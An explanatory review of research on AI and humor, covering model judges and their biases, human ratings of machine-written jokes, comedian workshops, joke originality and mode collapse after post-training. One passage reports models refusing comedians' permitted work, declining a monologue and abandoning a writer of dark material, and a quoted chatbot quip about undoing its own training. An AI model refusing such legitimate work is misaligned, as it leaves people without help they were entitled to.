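| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

The tuned model did slightly better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best, Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. The experts judged only 50 pairs of each type, so these differences are too small to rank the model against them. The experts were also asked which caption was funnier, not which one the crowd had preferred, whereas the tuned model had learned from thousands of the crowd's verdicts.

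People's scores on this task also depend heavily on who takes part. Vural and colleagues gave some of the same kinds of pairs to another professional, who agreed with the crowd on 60% of the easier ones and only 40% of the harder ones. A group of 21 non-experts scored 54.7% and 52.3%. The professional had scored 100% on other tests built from the contest's finalists, so poor comic judgment probably doesn't explain the disagreement with the crowd. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft more than the crowd does. OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for the task, scored 69% and 55%, better than this professional on both.

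### Did the model already know the audience?

The 15-point gain from tuning could mean that GPT-4o learned something new about these readers, or that it already had the knowledge and the prompts had failed to bring it out.

GPT-4o must already have been able to recognize many of the differences between a good caption and a mediocre one, because 279 cartoons are far too few to teach a model about pyramids, airlines and marriage, and the test used different cartoons. Training could then have taught it which of those differences these readers care about. Some of the differences may be superficial, such as length or polish. Training a version on the captions alone would show how much those contribute.

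It is less clear whether GPT-4o could also predict the readers' preferences. The personas' failure suggests that it could not, but a persona only works if it matches the audience, and the crowd may have little in common with a New York lawyer in her fifties. GPT-4o might predict such a lawyer's taste well and still get the crowd's wrong.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used jokes from Reddit to study how much of people's taste can be put into words. Language models proposed criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal, and scored each joke on them. A small model learned from Reddit votes how to weigh the scores. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a model that also learned directly from the jokes' full text.

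They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen popular joke gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Chance is 0.5, so the share of predictable taste that the criteria capture is

(AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For example, if the full model reached 0.70 and the criteria 0.67, the share would be 0.17 / 0.20, or 85%. Spangher and colleagues found about this share for Reddit jokes, which surprised them because they had expected humor to be among the hardest subjects to put into words. The share covers only the part of the voting that the full model could predict. No single criterion predicted votes well alone, and the strongest, how shareable a joke is, had an AUC of only 0.613.

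Language models could therefore score jokes on most of the qualities that mattered, but the votes determined which qualities to include and how much weight to give each. If the same is true of cartoon captions, tuning mainly taught GPT-4o how much this audience values qualities the model could already recognize. A good enough written description of the audience's taste might then provide much of the benefit of tuning, although writing it would probably require the votes.

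Zhou and colleagues could test this by training on different numbers of pairs. If 50 pairs produced most of the gain, tuning probably elicited a pattern the model had already learned. If accuracy kept rising over thousands of pairs, the model was probably learning the audience's taste from the tuning data.

### Funny to a model, irrelevant to people

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, examined what makes models rate a joke as funny. They took 200 oogiri prompts, half text and half images, and collected several kinds of answer to each, including answers written by models and answers that had received many, a middling number or few votes on oogiri websites. As a check, they added serious answers and popular answers to completely different prompts. Four Japanese speakers and three models rated each answer from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and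 five other qualities. The table shows the average funniness ratings.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, middling votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Popular answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
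| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The models could tell a serious answer from a joke, but they barely distinguished good jokes from bad ones. People's ratings of the most and least popular human answers differed by 1.33 points, while the models' ratings differed by only 0.13 to 0.25. Across all the answers, the models' funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. Disagreement among the raters can't explain correlations this low, because even if a single rater's reliability were only 0.2, the noise ceiling for an average of four raters would be about 0.71.

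People found answers written for different prompts the least funny of all, but Gemini rated them about as highly as the best human answers. GPT-4.1 rated their relevance to the prompt 2.62 out of 4, while people rated it 0.94. GPT-4.1 may have invented a connection, much as other models explained the wordplay in broken puns. A model that judges this way could choose an answer that has nothing to do with the prompt.

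Sakabe and colleagues conclude that people give the most weight to empathy in a joke, meaning how easily a reader can relate to the situation, while models give the most weight to novelty. One prompt asked for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. A popular human answer, that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!", scored 3.00 for empathy. GPT-4.1's answer asked whether the coupon now had zero calories and scored 1.25.

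The conclusion depends on which quality correlated most strongly with funniness, and the choice of answers affects those correlations. People rated answers written for other prompts as fairly novel but unfunny, which weakens the correlation between novelty and funniness in their ratings. GPT-4.1 rated the same answers as both novel and funny, which strengthens the correlation in its ratings. So part of the models' apparent preference for novelty may only reflect that they rated irrelevant answers as funny. Repeating the analysis with only the human answers to the right prompts would separate these two explanations.

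### Known biases of model judges

Model judges have well-documented biases outside humor too. *PromptOps* (2026) lists three: judges favor answers in a certain position, long or fluent answers, and answers by models from their own family. It adds that choosing a more capable judge does not by itself remove these biases.

Position bias is the easiest bias to deal with. A researcher can show the judge each pair in both orders, as Baluja did with explanations of puns, and count a win only if the judge picks the same item both times.

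Length is harder, because a longer joke may really be better. In an example from *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 15 jokes about a headline saying that experts "weigh in" on body wipes. Two rambling jokes of over 160 words tied for the top score, while a shorter one about experts standing on a scale came near the bottom. Ajayi and Mitra thought the shorter joke was better, but that is their own taste, and a 44-word joke also tied for first.

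Self-preference is even harder to prove. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better. In a small trial by Ajayi and Mitra with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged a tournament that included their own jokes. Each chose its own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that involved one. When Llama judged the same models on 300 headlines, GPT-5's jokes won 84% of their comparisons and Gemini's won 62.6%. GPT-5 therefore chose its own jokes about as often as Llama did, while Gemini chose its own much more often than Llama did, which looks like real bias.

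In Sakabe's study, all three models rated machine-written answers about as highly as the best human ones, or higher, but they did not rate their own answers highest. GPT-4.1 and Claude both preferred Gemini's answers to their own, and people also preferred Gemini's to those of the other two models. This looks more like a general preference for machine-written jokes than a preference for their own.

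Judges also tend to give nearly everything the same score. Ajayi and Mitra had Llama rate about 12,000 jokes on four qualities and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. The combined score was exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes. On a scale from 1 to 20, 83% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. Such scores barely help in choosing among jokes, even if the few differences are correct.

### A tournament with model judges

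Because of these failures, Ajayi and Mitra used pairwise comparisons for HumorRank, a ranking of nine models by the jokes they write. Each model wrote one joke per prompt for 300 news headlines and a more varied set of 400 prompts, which included neutral facts, everyday situations and more headlines. A judge compared every pair of jokes written for the same prompt, making 36 comparisons per prompt and 25,200 in total.

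The judge saw the prompt and two jokes. It gave a short reason, named a winner or declared a tie, and chose the winner's strengths and the loser's faults from fixed lists. The lists, which include incongruity, wordplay, conciseness and weak punchlines, draw on the General Theory of Verbal Humor. An earlier prompt that asked for long reasoning produced ties about 62% of the time, so in the final prompt Ajayi and Mitra told the judge to trust its first impression. They also varied the order of the jokes across comparisons. This helps cancel position bias in the overall ranking, but a single verdict may still depend on the order.

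In Bradley-Terry ratings computed from the verdicts, GPT-5 came first and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 second on both sets of prompts. Llama, the main judge, put its own jokes eighth out of nine, which is good evidence that it did not favor itself.

A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, then decided all the same comparisons. To compare the two rankings, Ajayi and Mitra used Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

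C is the number of pairs of models that both judges ranked in the same order, and D is the number they ranked in opposite orders. On each set of prompts, the judges agreed on 34 of the 36 pairs, so τ = 32/36, or 0.889. On the headlines, they disagreed only over whether Gemini was better than two models just below it.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (tau = 0.889), but people might rank them differently, because both judges could make the same mistakes.

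Llama and Qwen gave the same verdict in 82.9% of individual comparisons, which puts only a loose limit on their accuracy. Suppose there were no ties and we knew which joke people preferred in every pair. Whenever the judges disagreed, exactly one of them would be right, so if they were equally accurate, each would be right in half of those cases, or about 8.5% of all comparisons. When they agreed, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Their accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 91%.

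In one HumorRank test, the judges agreed more when they had less evidence, but the ranking they agreed on was probably worse. To save money, Ajayi and Mitra tried using only 8 of the 36 comparisons per prompt. On the 400 varied prompts, agreement between the judges rose to a perfect 1.0, but their shared ranking differed from both of their full rankings. HumorGen-7B, a model that Llama had placed third and Qwen fourth, fell to sixth for both. The judges had compared the same small selection of pairs, so any quirk in that selection affected both of them.

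Ajayi and Mitra also tested other judges and rejected them, partly because the verdicts of the two they kept seemed more coherent. Two judges chosen at random might have agreed less.

Only a comparison with people can show how accurately a model predicts what they find funny. Three master's students judged 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 between two students and from 0.43 to 0.46 between Llama and each student. So Llama agreed with these students about as well as they agreed with each other, which is the comparison *PromptOps* recommends. This is encouraging and suggests that Llama was about as useful as a fourth student, but a judge that had fully captured the students' shared taste would agree with each of them noticeably better than they agreed with one another. Ninety pairs of jokes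 are also far too few to check the ranking of nine models, since they allow only two or three comparisons for each pair of models.

The model judge used to evaluate HumorGen-7B did less well. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and the judge matched their consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. Random guessing would have matched about half if ties were rare.

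## How people rate the jokes that models write

People are the final judges of whether a model writes good jokes. Most researchers who have collected their ratings mixed a model's jokes with jokes by human writers and had people rate both. The results depend heavily on who the human writers were and how many of their jokes were discarded before the ratings.

### Against amateurs

For *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Gorenz and Schwarz gave 105 American crowd workers nine comic tasks in October 2023. Three asked for a new meaning for an acronym such as "C.O.W.", and three asked for a funny way to complete a line, for example about a little-known room in the White House. The other three asked for a "roast", an honest and insulting reply to, say, a friend who has just sung terribly. For each task, each worker wrote one answer and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote 20. Another 200 crowd workers rated a random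 selection of the answers on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing who had written them.

Raters gave ChatGPT's answers an average funniness score of 2.63 and people's answers 2.20. ChatGPT got the higher average from 69.5% of the raters, and people got it from 26.5%. ChatGPT did better than 87% of the human writers on roasts, 73% on acronyms and 63% on completing lines. Its success with roasts surprised Gorenz and Schwarz because its makers had trained it to avoid offensive language.

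The comparison between ChatGPT and the human writers was fair in one important way, because nobody picked the best answers from either side. But the writers were a low standard to compare against, since they weren't comedians and earned $2.58 for the whole session. ChatGPT's average rating was also below the midpoint of the scale, so its typical answer was not very funny.

### Against jokes that somebody has already picked

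For a harder comparison, Gorenz and Schwarz pasted 50 local-news headlines from *The Onion* into a prompt and asked ChatGPT for 20 more in the same style. Each of 217 psychology students rated five headlines from each source. *The Onion*'s headlines averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT's averaged 2.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

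Gorenz and Schwarz conclude that ChatGPT's headlines were comparable in quality to the professionals', which is a little too strong. Their figures are compatible with anything from a tiny lead for ChatGPT to a lead of about 0.28 points for *The Onion*. More students preferred *The Onion* (48.8%) than ChatGPT (36.9%). A gap this large would arise about 7% of the time if students were equally likely to prefer either.

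However, *The Onion*'s editors had rejected nearly everything else their writers proposed, while ChatGPT's 20 headlines were unfiltered. The editors and the students probably wanted different things, since only 22 of the 217 students followed *The Onion*. If their tastes had matched, an unfiltered writer would have to be far better than the newspaper's staff to come this close. The task also suited ChatGPT because it could choose its own subjects. In the study by Horvitz and colleagues, GPT-4 had to turn particular serious headlines into satire, and it did much worse than *The Onion*.

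*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared models' captions with human captions that were even more heavily selected. The paper published more than 250 million ratings of captions from the New Yorker contest. Models wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each set with sets of ten that readers had submitted. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's set.

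| | Readers' top 10 | Ranks 200–209 | Ranks 1000–1009 | Middle of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5 | 52.7 | 62.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 69.2 | 79.1 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54.4 | 70.9 | 81.9 | 88.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged Claude's captions slightly better than the ten best of about 6,000 entries. But six crowd workers preferred Claude's captions to the top ten only 34% of the time, and a former New Yorker cartoon editor preferred them 1.6% of the time.

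The crowd workers were not very good at recognizing the top ten captions. They preferred these to captions ranked around 1,000 only 56% to 64% of the time, depending on the method. They preferred the top ten to Claude's captions 66% of the time, so they apparently thought Claude's were no better than the ones ranked around 1,000, which GPT-4 Turbo had rated much worse than Claude's. Six workers are too few to settle the matter, but their choices are still better evidence of what people find funny than a model's ratings are.

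The expert explained that the human captions were better phrased and more concise, "even independent from being funny". His verdict was therefore partly about style, and he may also have recognized the machine's captions by their wordiness. But the captions differed in more than length. For one cartoon, apparently of aliens at a shopping mall, the winning human caption was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" Claude's caption was one word shorter and had the aliens heading for the food court to get "Jupiter fries". The human writer found a question that a shopper would ask but only an alien would need to, while Claude just added a planet's name to a snack.

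### Better on average, worse at the top

A model can write better jokes than people on average even when people write the best ones. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) reported this pattern for memes made by adding new captions about work, food or sports to well-known pictures. In the study, 98 people wrote captions, about half of them with GPT-4o's help. They had up to five minutes per picture and then chose their three favorites. GPT-4o also wrote captions alone. A second group of 98 people rated 150 memes of each kind (by people alone, by people with GPT-4o, and by GPT-4o alone).

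Memes that GPT-4o made alone got the highest average ratings for funniness, even though people had submitted only their favorites. People who had GPT-4o's help did no better than people who worked alone. The model's advantage came mainly from memes about work, and the differences for memes about food and sports were not significant. However, people working alone made most of the four funniest memes.

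The finding about averages is fairly solid, but the one about the top four is weak. If all three groups were equally good, one of them would still supply at least three of the top four about a third of the time. Each meme also had only about 11 ratings, so luck helped decide which four ranked highest.

Still, the pattern is easy to explain if people's jokes vary more in quality than a model's. Suppose the quality of each group of jokes follows a bell curve. People's jokes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's have an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. These invented numbers give the following shares of jokes above each level.

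| Quality above | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The model's joke would win about 60% of random pairings, but people would write about ten times as many jokes above 2. With μ for an average and σ for a standard deviation, the lead changes hands at

(μ_model σ_people − μ_people σ_model) / (σ_people − σ_model),

which is 0.75 here. Someone who needs a passable joke for a birthday card should ask the model, while a television show that throws away nearly everything should hire the people.

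The human jokes may vary more in quality because they came from dozens of writers with different talents, while GPT-4o is in effect a single writer. There is little direct evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues found that models' captions varied less in meaning than people's, but ten captions on the same theme can still range from dreadful to excellent. The pattern also doesn't always hold, since ChatGPT wrote two of the four top-rated headlines in the comparison with *The Onion*.

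Averaging ratings can also hide the best jokes, because a joke that delights half the audience and bores the rest can score lower than one that everybody finds fairly funny.

### In front of an audience

Professional comedians have mostly been unimpressed. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 of them, held at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and later online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) or Google's Bard. On average, they rated the model 54.6 as a creative tool, on an index from 0 to 100 where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

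The comedians found the models useful for quick first drafts and for structuring scenes, but they usually had to supply the punchlines themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Some of the failures were refusals. A model declined to write a comic monologue about Asian women but wrote one from the point of view of a white man. Another stopped helping a comedian who writes dark material, apparently because it took the jokes as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Such refusals aren't evidence that the models couldn't have written the jokes.

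All 20 comedians already used AI in their work, so they were probably friendlier to it than most of their colleagues, which makes their complaints more convincing. But they knew they were judging a machine, and no audience heard the results. Mirowski and colleagues also note that more elaborate prompting might have produced better material. Stage experience may matter too, since *Refusal is Not Safety!* (2026), a study with 45 stand-up comedians, found that comedians use models differently depending on how much of it they have.

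Several comedians thought the problem went deeper than the wording. A routine depends on who is on stage and where, and one of them pointed out that what works in Los Angeles may fail in Raleigh. A chatbot has no information about the venue or audience unless somebody describes them. The problem with averages also came up when another comedian said that "the broader appeal something has, the less great it could be".

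Gorenz and Schwarz cite research in which people often rated jokes as less funny in plain text than in richer formats such as video. A text-only study compares human and machine jokes in the same format, but it can miss jokes that need a performer.

*Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) measured how much live audiences laughed at jokes by a professional writer and jokes by Witscript, a program that combines a language model with Toplyn's methods for writing comedy. Witscript's jokes got as much laughter as the professional's.

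This is the most favorable result for machines so far, but it rests on about 55 audience members across the shows. Laughter is contagious, as the slides for *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (2025) acknowledge, so 55 people in a few rooms provide much less evidence than 55 people who each listen alone. Toplyn also has a stake in the outcome. According to Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025), he wrote for David Letterman and Jay Leno before he built Witscript, which costs $5.99 a month. The result therefore shows what a model can do when an expert has designed the whole process around it, and simply asking a chatbot for a joke would probably work less well.

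### Newer models

Few researchers have compared jokes by models from 2025 or 2026 with jokes by people. Sakabe and colleagues did so for oogiri with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People rated Gemini's answers highest of the three, but still just below human answers that had received a middling number of votes. Ajayi and Mitra, and *HumorGen*, tested GPT-5 and Kimi K2, but only against other models. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a joke-writing competition that also ranked programs against each other, though people did the voting.

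The newest test is *LaughBench*, which one person posted online in July 2026. The tester asked models for new jokes and noted whether any caused laughter. None did, but jokes from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable occasionally drew a smile, which the tester took as a sign of progress over earlier models.

The post argues that laughter is a good measure because it is fairly objective: "You laugh or you don't." That is true of one person on one occasion, but somebody else might have laughed. The tester also knew that every joke came from a machine and included no human jokes for comparison. People reading alone rarely laugh aloud even at good jokes, so a professional's jokes might have failed too. When a reader asked for the jokes that had made the tester smile, the tester replied that they were forgotten, so nobody else can judge them.

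Even taken at face value, the *LaughBench* results don't contradict the studies in which models did well. Making someone laugh aloud is a high standard, like the one in the bottom row of the table above, and a model could be funnier than most people on average and still almost never meet it.

Anthropic was more positive in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports how the company tested the model. It states that the company's Opus models mostly recycle puns from the internet, whereas Mythos Preview writes "decent and seemingly novel ones". It gives three examples:

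- "The Bayesian said he'd probably be at the party, but he'd update me."
- A philosopher afraid of commitment was "Kierke-guarding his options".
- "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection."

Anthropic's staff chose these examples, and the system card doesn't report how many puns they rejected or whether anyone outside the company found them funny. All three puns use a term from someone's profession to describe their social life. They are good evidence that the model can write puns of this form neatly, but they give little reason to think it can do much else.

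The system card's better jokes come from a chatbot on the company's internal messaging system. When an employee asked which training run it would undo, the bot answered, "whichever one taught me to say 'i don't have preferences'". This fits a comment by a reader of *LaughBench*, who found models funnier when they make a witty remark in ordinary writing than when asked for a joke. If that is generally true, most of the tests in this section use the wrong method to elicit humor.

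### Knowing who wrote the joke

The line about preferences is funny only because a machine wrote it, and raters who weren't told this would miss the point of such jokes. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, points out that researchers have seldom considered how audiences react to jokes about the AI itself.

For most other writing, knowing that a machine wrote it probably lowers the rating. The news report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,682 people judged short stories. They rated ChatGPT's stories above people's, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. Gorenz and Schwarz cite a similar effect in comedy, where people found the same written jokes funnier when they thought the comedian Chris Rock was the author.

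Whether raters knew that a model wrote the jokes could explain part of the disagreement between studies. Gorenz and Schwarz hid the source and got a favorable result, while the comedians in the workshops and *LaughBench*'s author knew the source and were disappointed. But these tests also differed in their raters, tasks and models, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from knowing the source.

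In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, participants read that an AI called JOSH had written all the jokes, although 60 came from people on Reddit and 20 from GPT-2, an early language model. Telling a second group that people had written the same jokes would isolate the effect of the AI label on ratings. Researchers who hide the source should also ask raters to guess it afterwards, since a wordy style can reveal that a model wrote the joke.

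### Whether the joke is new

A model may get a high rating for repeating a good joke that somebody else wrote. This is a real risk with simple prompts. Popular Science's *ChatGPT is, scientifically speaking, not funny* reports that over 90% of more than 1,000 requests to ChatGPT produced one of the same 25 jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz searched the web for ChatGPT's headlines and found no copies, but a search can easily miss a joke that the model has reworded.

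Gorenz and Schwarz excluded 18 of their original 123 writers because they admitted pasting in answers from a website or an AI tool. Others may have done the same without admitting it, so some of the jokes counted as human may have come from ChatGPT.

*Are AI-generated Jokes Truly Original?* (Amir, 2025) proposes a way to test originality without access to a model's training data. The first step is to separate a joke's "essence" from its wording. The essence consists of the script opposition and the logical mechanism, which Amir simplifies to two topics and an association that connects them. In a New Yorker cartoon of a cross between a wolf and a car, for example, the topics are "wolf" and "car", and one possible connection is "hybrid".

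That cartoon also shows why similarity doesn't prove copying. 1,096 of the contest's entrants (17%) submitted jokes about a hybrid, and most presumably thought of it independently. Mythos Preview could also have come up with its cartographer joke independently, since anyone who tries to connect maps with marriage may arrive at "projection".

Amir then estimates how many jokes are possible. If a language has N nouns and each pair of nouns has about ten connections, the number of jokes is

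N² × 10 / 2,

where the division by 2 reflects the fact that the order of the nouns doesn't matter. The roughly 14,000 nouns that an adult knows give about 1 billion jokes, and the 80,000 in a dictionary give 32 billion. At 20 tokens each, 32 billion jokes would fill between 6% and 64% of the training text of a large model. Little of that text is humorous, so a model cannot have seen every possible joke.

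The estimate is generous, because it assumes that any two nouns can make a joke. It also doesn't show that a particular joke is new. Even if most possible jokes have never been written, a writer who sticks to popular subjects will still produce familiar ones. Amir recognizes this, and notes that both comedians and models keep returning to these subjects.

Amir proposes choosing the subjects of the jokes at random, because an existing joke is unlikely to fit a random pair. The researcher draws two nouns, asks models and people for a joke about them, and has independent raters judge the results. Amir tried this with "apple" and "chair", asking why the apple sat alone on the chair. Grok 3 answered that the apple couldn't find its "ripe match", and Amir answered that Newton was late that day.

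Grok's answer would work for a pear or a banana, so the model may have reused a stock joke about fruit. Amir's answer works only with an apple, which makes it more likely to be original. Researchers could check every joke this way by replacing one noun and seeing whether the punchline still works. Neither answer makes much use of the chair, so even Amir's joke would pass only for the apple.

Amir expects random nouns to produce weaker jokes than subjects that people care about, and few comedians would choose to write about a zephyr and quixotism, another of his pairs. The comparison between people and models is still fair because both get the same nouns, but the scores will probably understate how funny either can be.

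## Why models repeat themselves, and what better prompts change

People who ask a chatbot for a joke often get an old one. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times in early 2023, each time in a new conversation. The same 25 jokes accounted for 909 of the 1,008 they received. The most frequent, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field". Half of the total consisted of that joke and three others, about a tomato that sees the salad dressing, a math book with too many problems, and atoms that make up everything.

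All 25 jokes were already on the internet. About half of the remaining 99 were modified versions of the common ones, and some of these no longer worked. For example, in one existing joke a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT combined them into a joke about a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly.

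The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows how little a plain request can reveal. Jentzsch and Kersting tried ten different wordings, which made no noticeable difference to the jokes. In a thousand attempts, they saw only about 50 jokes besides the familiar ones. Naming a subject helped more. When they asked for jokes about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote a weak but different one about a neural network that goes to therapy because it is "suffering from overfitting".

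### Post-training, the request or the model

People who experiment with language models disagree about why the models' jokes are so poor. Some blame post-training, arguing that the base version of GPT-3 was already good at satire and that later models lost this ability when they were trained as assistants.

Others blame the way models are asked for jokes. Few people can invent a good joke on command, and most are funnier when a conversation gives them something to react to. A tester could give the model something to react to by having it write an online comment thread in which a witty character replies to everyone else.

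Another possibility is that the models can't write good original jokes. Someone who has spent hours trying different prompts on several assistants without getting one has some reason to think so.

These explanations predict different results. If post-training made the jokes worse, a base model should write better ones than the assistant built from it. If the prompt is the problem, the same assistant should improve with a different prompt. If the model lacks the ability, neither change should help much. Post-training and the prompt could also both contribute, because post-training may have made the assistant's answers depend heavily on how people ask.

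### How ratings can favor familiar jokes

During post-training, people usually compare answers to the same request. In the standard method, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this process causes mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few typical answers, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this preference typicality bias and write the reward as

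r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here x is the request, y is an answer, r_true is the answer's true quality, and ε is noise. The probability that the base model gives this answer, π_ref(y | x), serves as a measure of how typical it is. If α is greater than zero, typical answers get a bonus unrelated to their quality.

Training then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times its distance from the base model. This problem has a known solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

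π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Substituting the first formula into this gives

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Typicality bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power, γ, greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely at the expense of unlikely ones. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 5, the trained model will tell them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time. Training amplified the raters' slight preference for the familiar, though they never said the first joke was better.

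A rarer joke can make up for this by being better. If the base model gives two jokes the probabilities p and q, with p the larger, the rarer joke matches or beats the other only if its true reward is higher by at least α ln(p/q). This is a problem for comedy, because the best punchline is often one that few people would predict.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

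Some of this may not be bias, because typical wording is often clearer, and a clear answer is more helpful. The answers also weren't jokes, and a rater who has heard the scarecrow joke many times might mark it down for being familiar. In that case, α for jokes would be smaller or even negative.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training on example answers can leave a model's outputs too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

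### Base models and the assistants built from them

Tulu 3 is a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training, so researchers can see which stages reduce variety. Zhang and colleagues had these versions continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning, with 100% being the most varied. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences.

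About 70% of the loss therefore came before the preference stage. Typicality bias in people's comparisons can't explain that part, although the people who wrote or chose the example answers may also have favored conventional text. Some of the base model's variety may also come from following instructions poorly.

Varied output isn't necessarily good, so *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had people judge poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 and two assistants built from it. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four subjects, such as coffee and sleep. People saw the poems in pairs and picked the more original one, the more pleasant one, or the one they preferred.

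The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, a result with a 1 in 81 chance if the three models were equally original. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote people's favorite on only one subject. One of its poems about coffee ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while one of the assistants called coffee "a soothing friend". Across all the poems, people's preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality.

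This supports the view that post-training makes models somewhat less original. It also suggests why developers might not notice, since the people whose preferences guide the training don't reward originality much. It is weaker evidence that base models are funnier, because the contest was small and neither study compared jokes. An odd line can make a poem seem original even if it makes little sense, but a joke fails if its punchline makes no sense.

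West and Potts also asked the models for random numbers from 0 to 10. When asked for one number at a time, the assistants answered 7 far too often. When asked for ten in a row, they repeated numbers less often than chance would predict, but their answers were much more evenly distributed, so they were evidently able to produce the other numbers all along.

### Asking for several jokes at once

Asking for several answers at once also reduces repetition in jokes. The most typical response to a request for one joke about coffee is the most typical coffee joke, but a request for five typically gets a list, and such lists rarely repeat a joke.

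Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, adds one more step. The user asks the model for five answers, sampled at random from the full range of possible answers, and for the probability of each. Another version allows only answers with a probability below 0.10. In theory, this should bring back the spread of answers that the base model learned, because the most typical response to such a request is a description of that spread.

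In one example, a model was asked five times for a joke about cars and gave the same one each time, about a flat tire and a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote five different jokes, including one about a sheep that drives a "Lamb-orghini".

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 jokes on each of 100 subjects from ten models. The table shows how much the jokes differed in meaning and how a model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored their quality. Both scales run to 100, and the last row averages the results of all ten models.

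| | Variety: one joke | Variety: list of five | Variety: Verbalized Sampling | Quality: one joke | Quality: list of five | Quality: Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 19.8 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| o3 | 49.2 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
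| Ten models | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Variety roughly doubled, but most of the gain came from asking for a list, which added 27.5 points on average. Asking for probabilities as well added only another 5. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the averages followed the same pattern: 1.83 for single jokes, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. On other kinds of question, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for a list of all the answers, or slightly worse.

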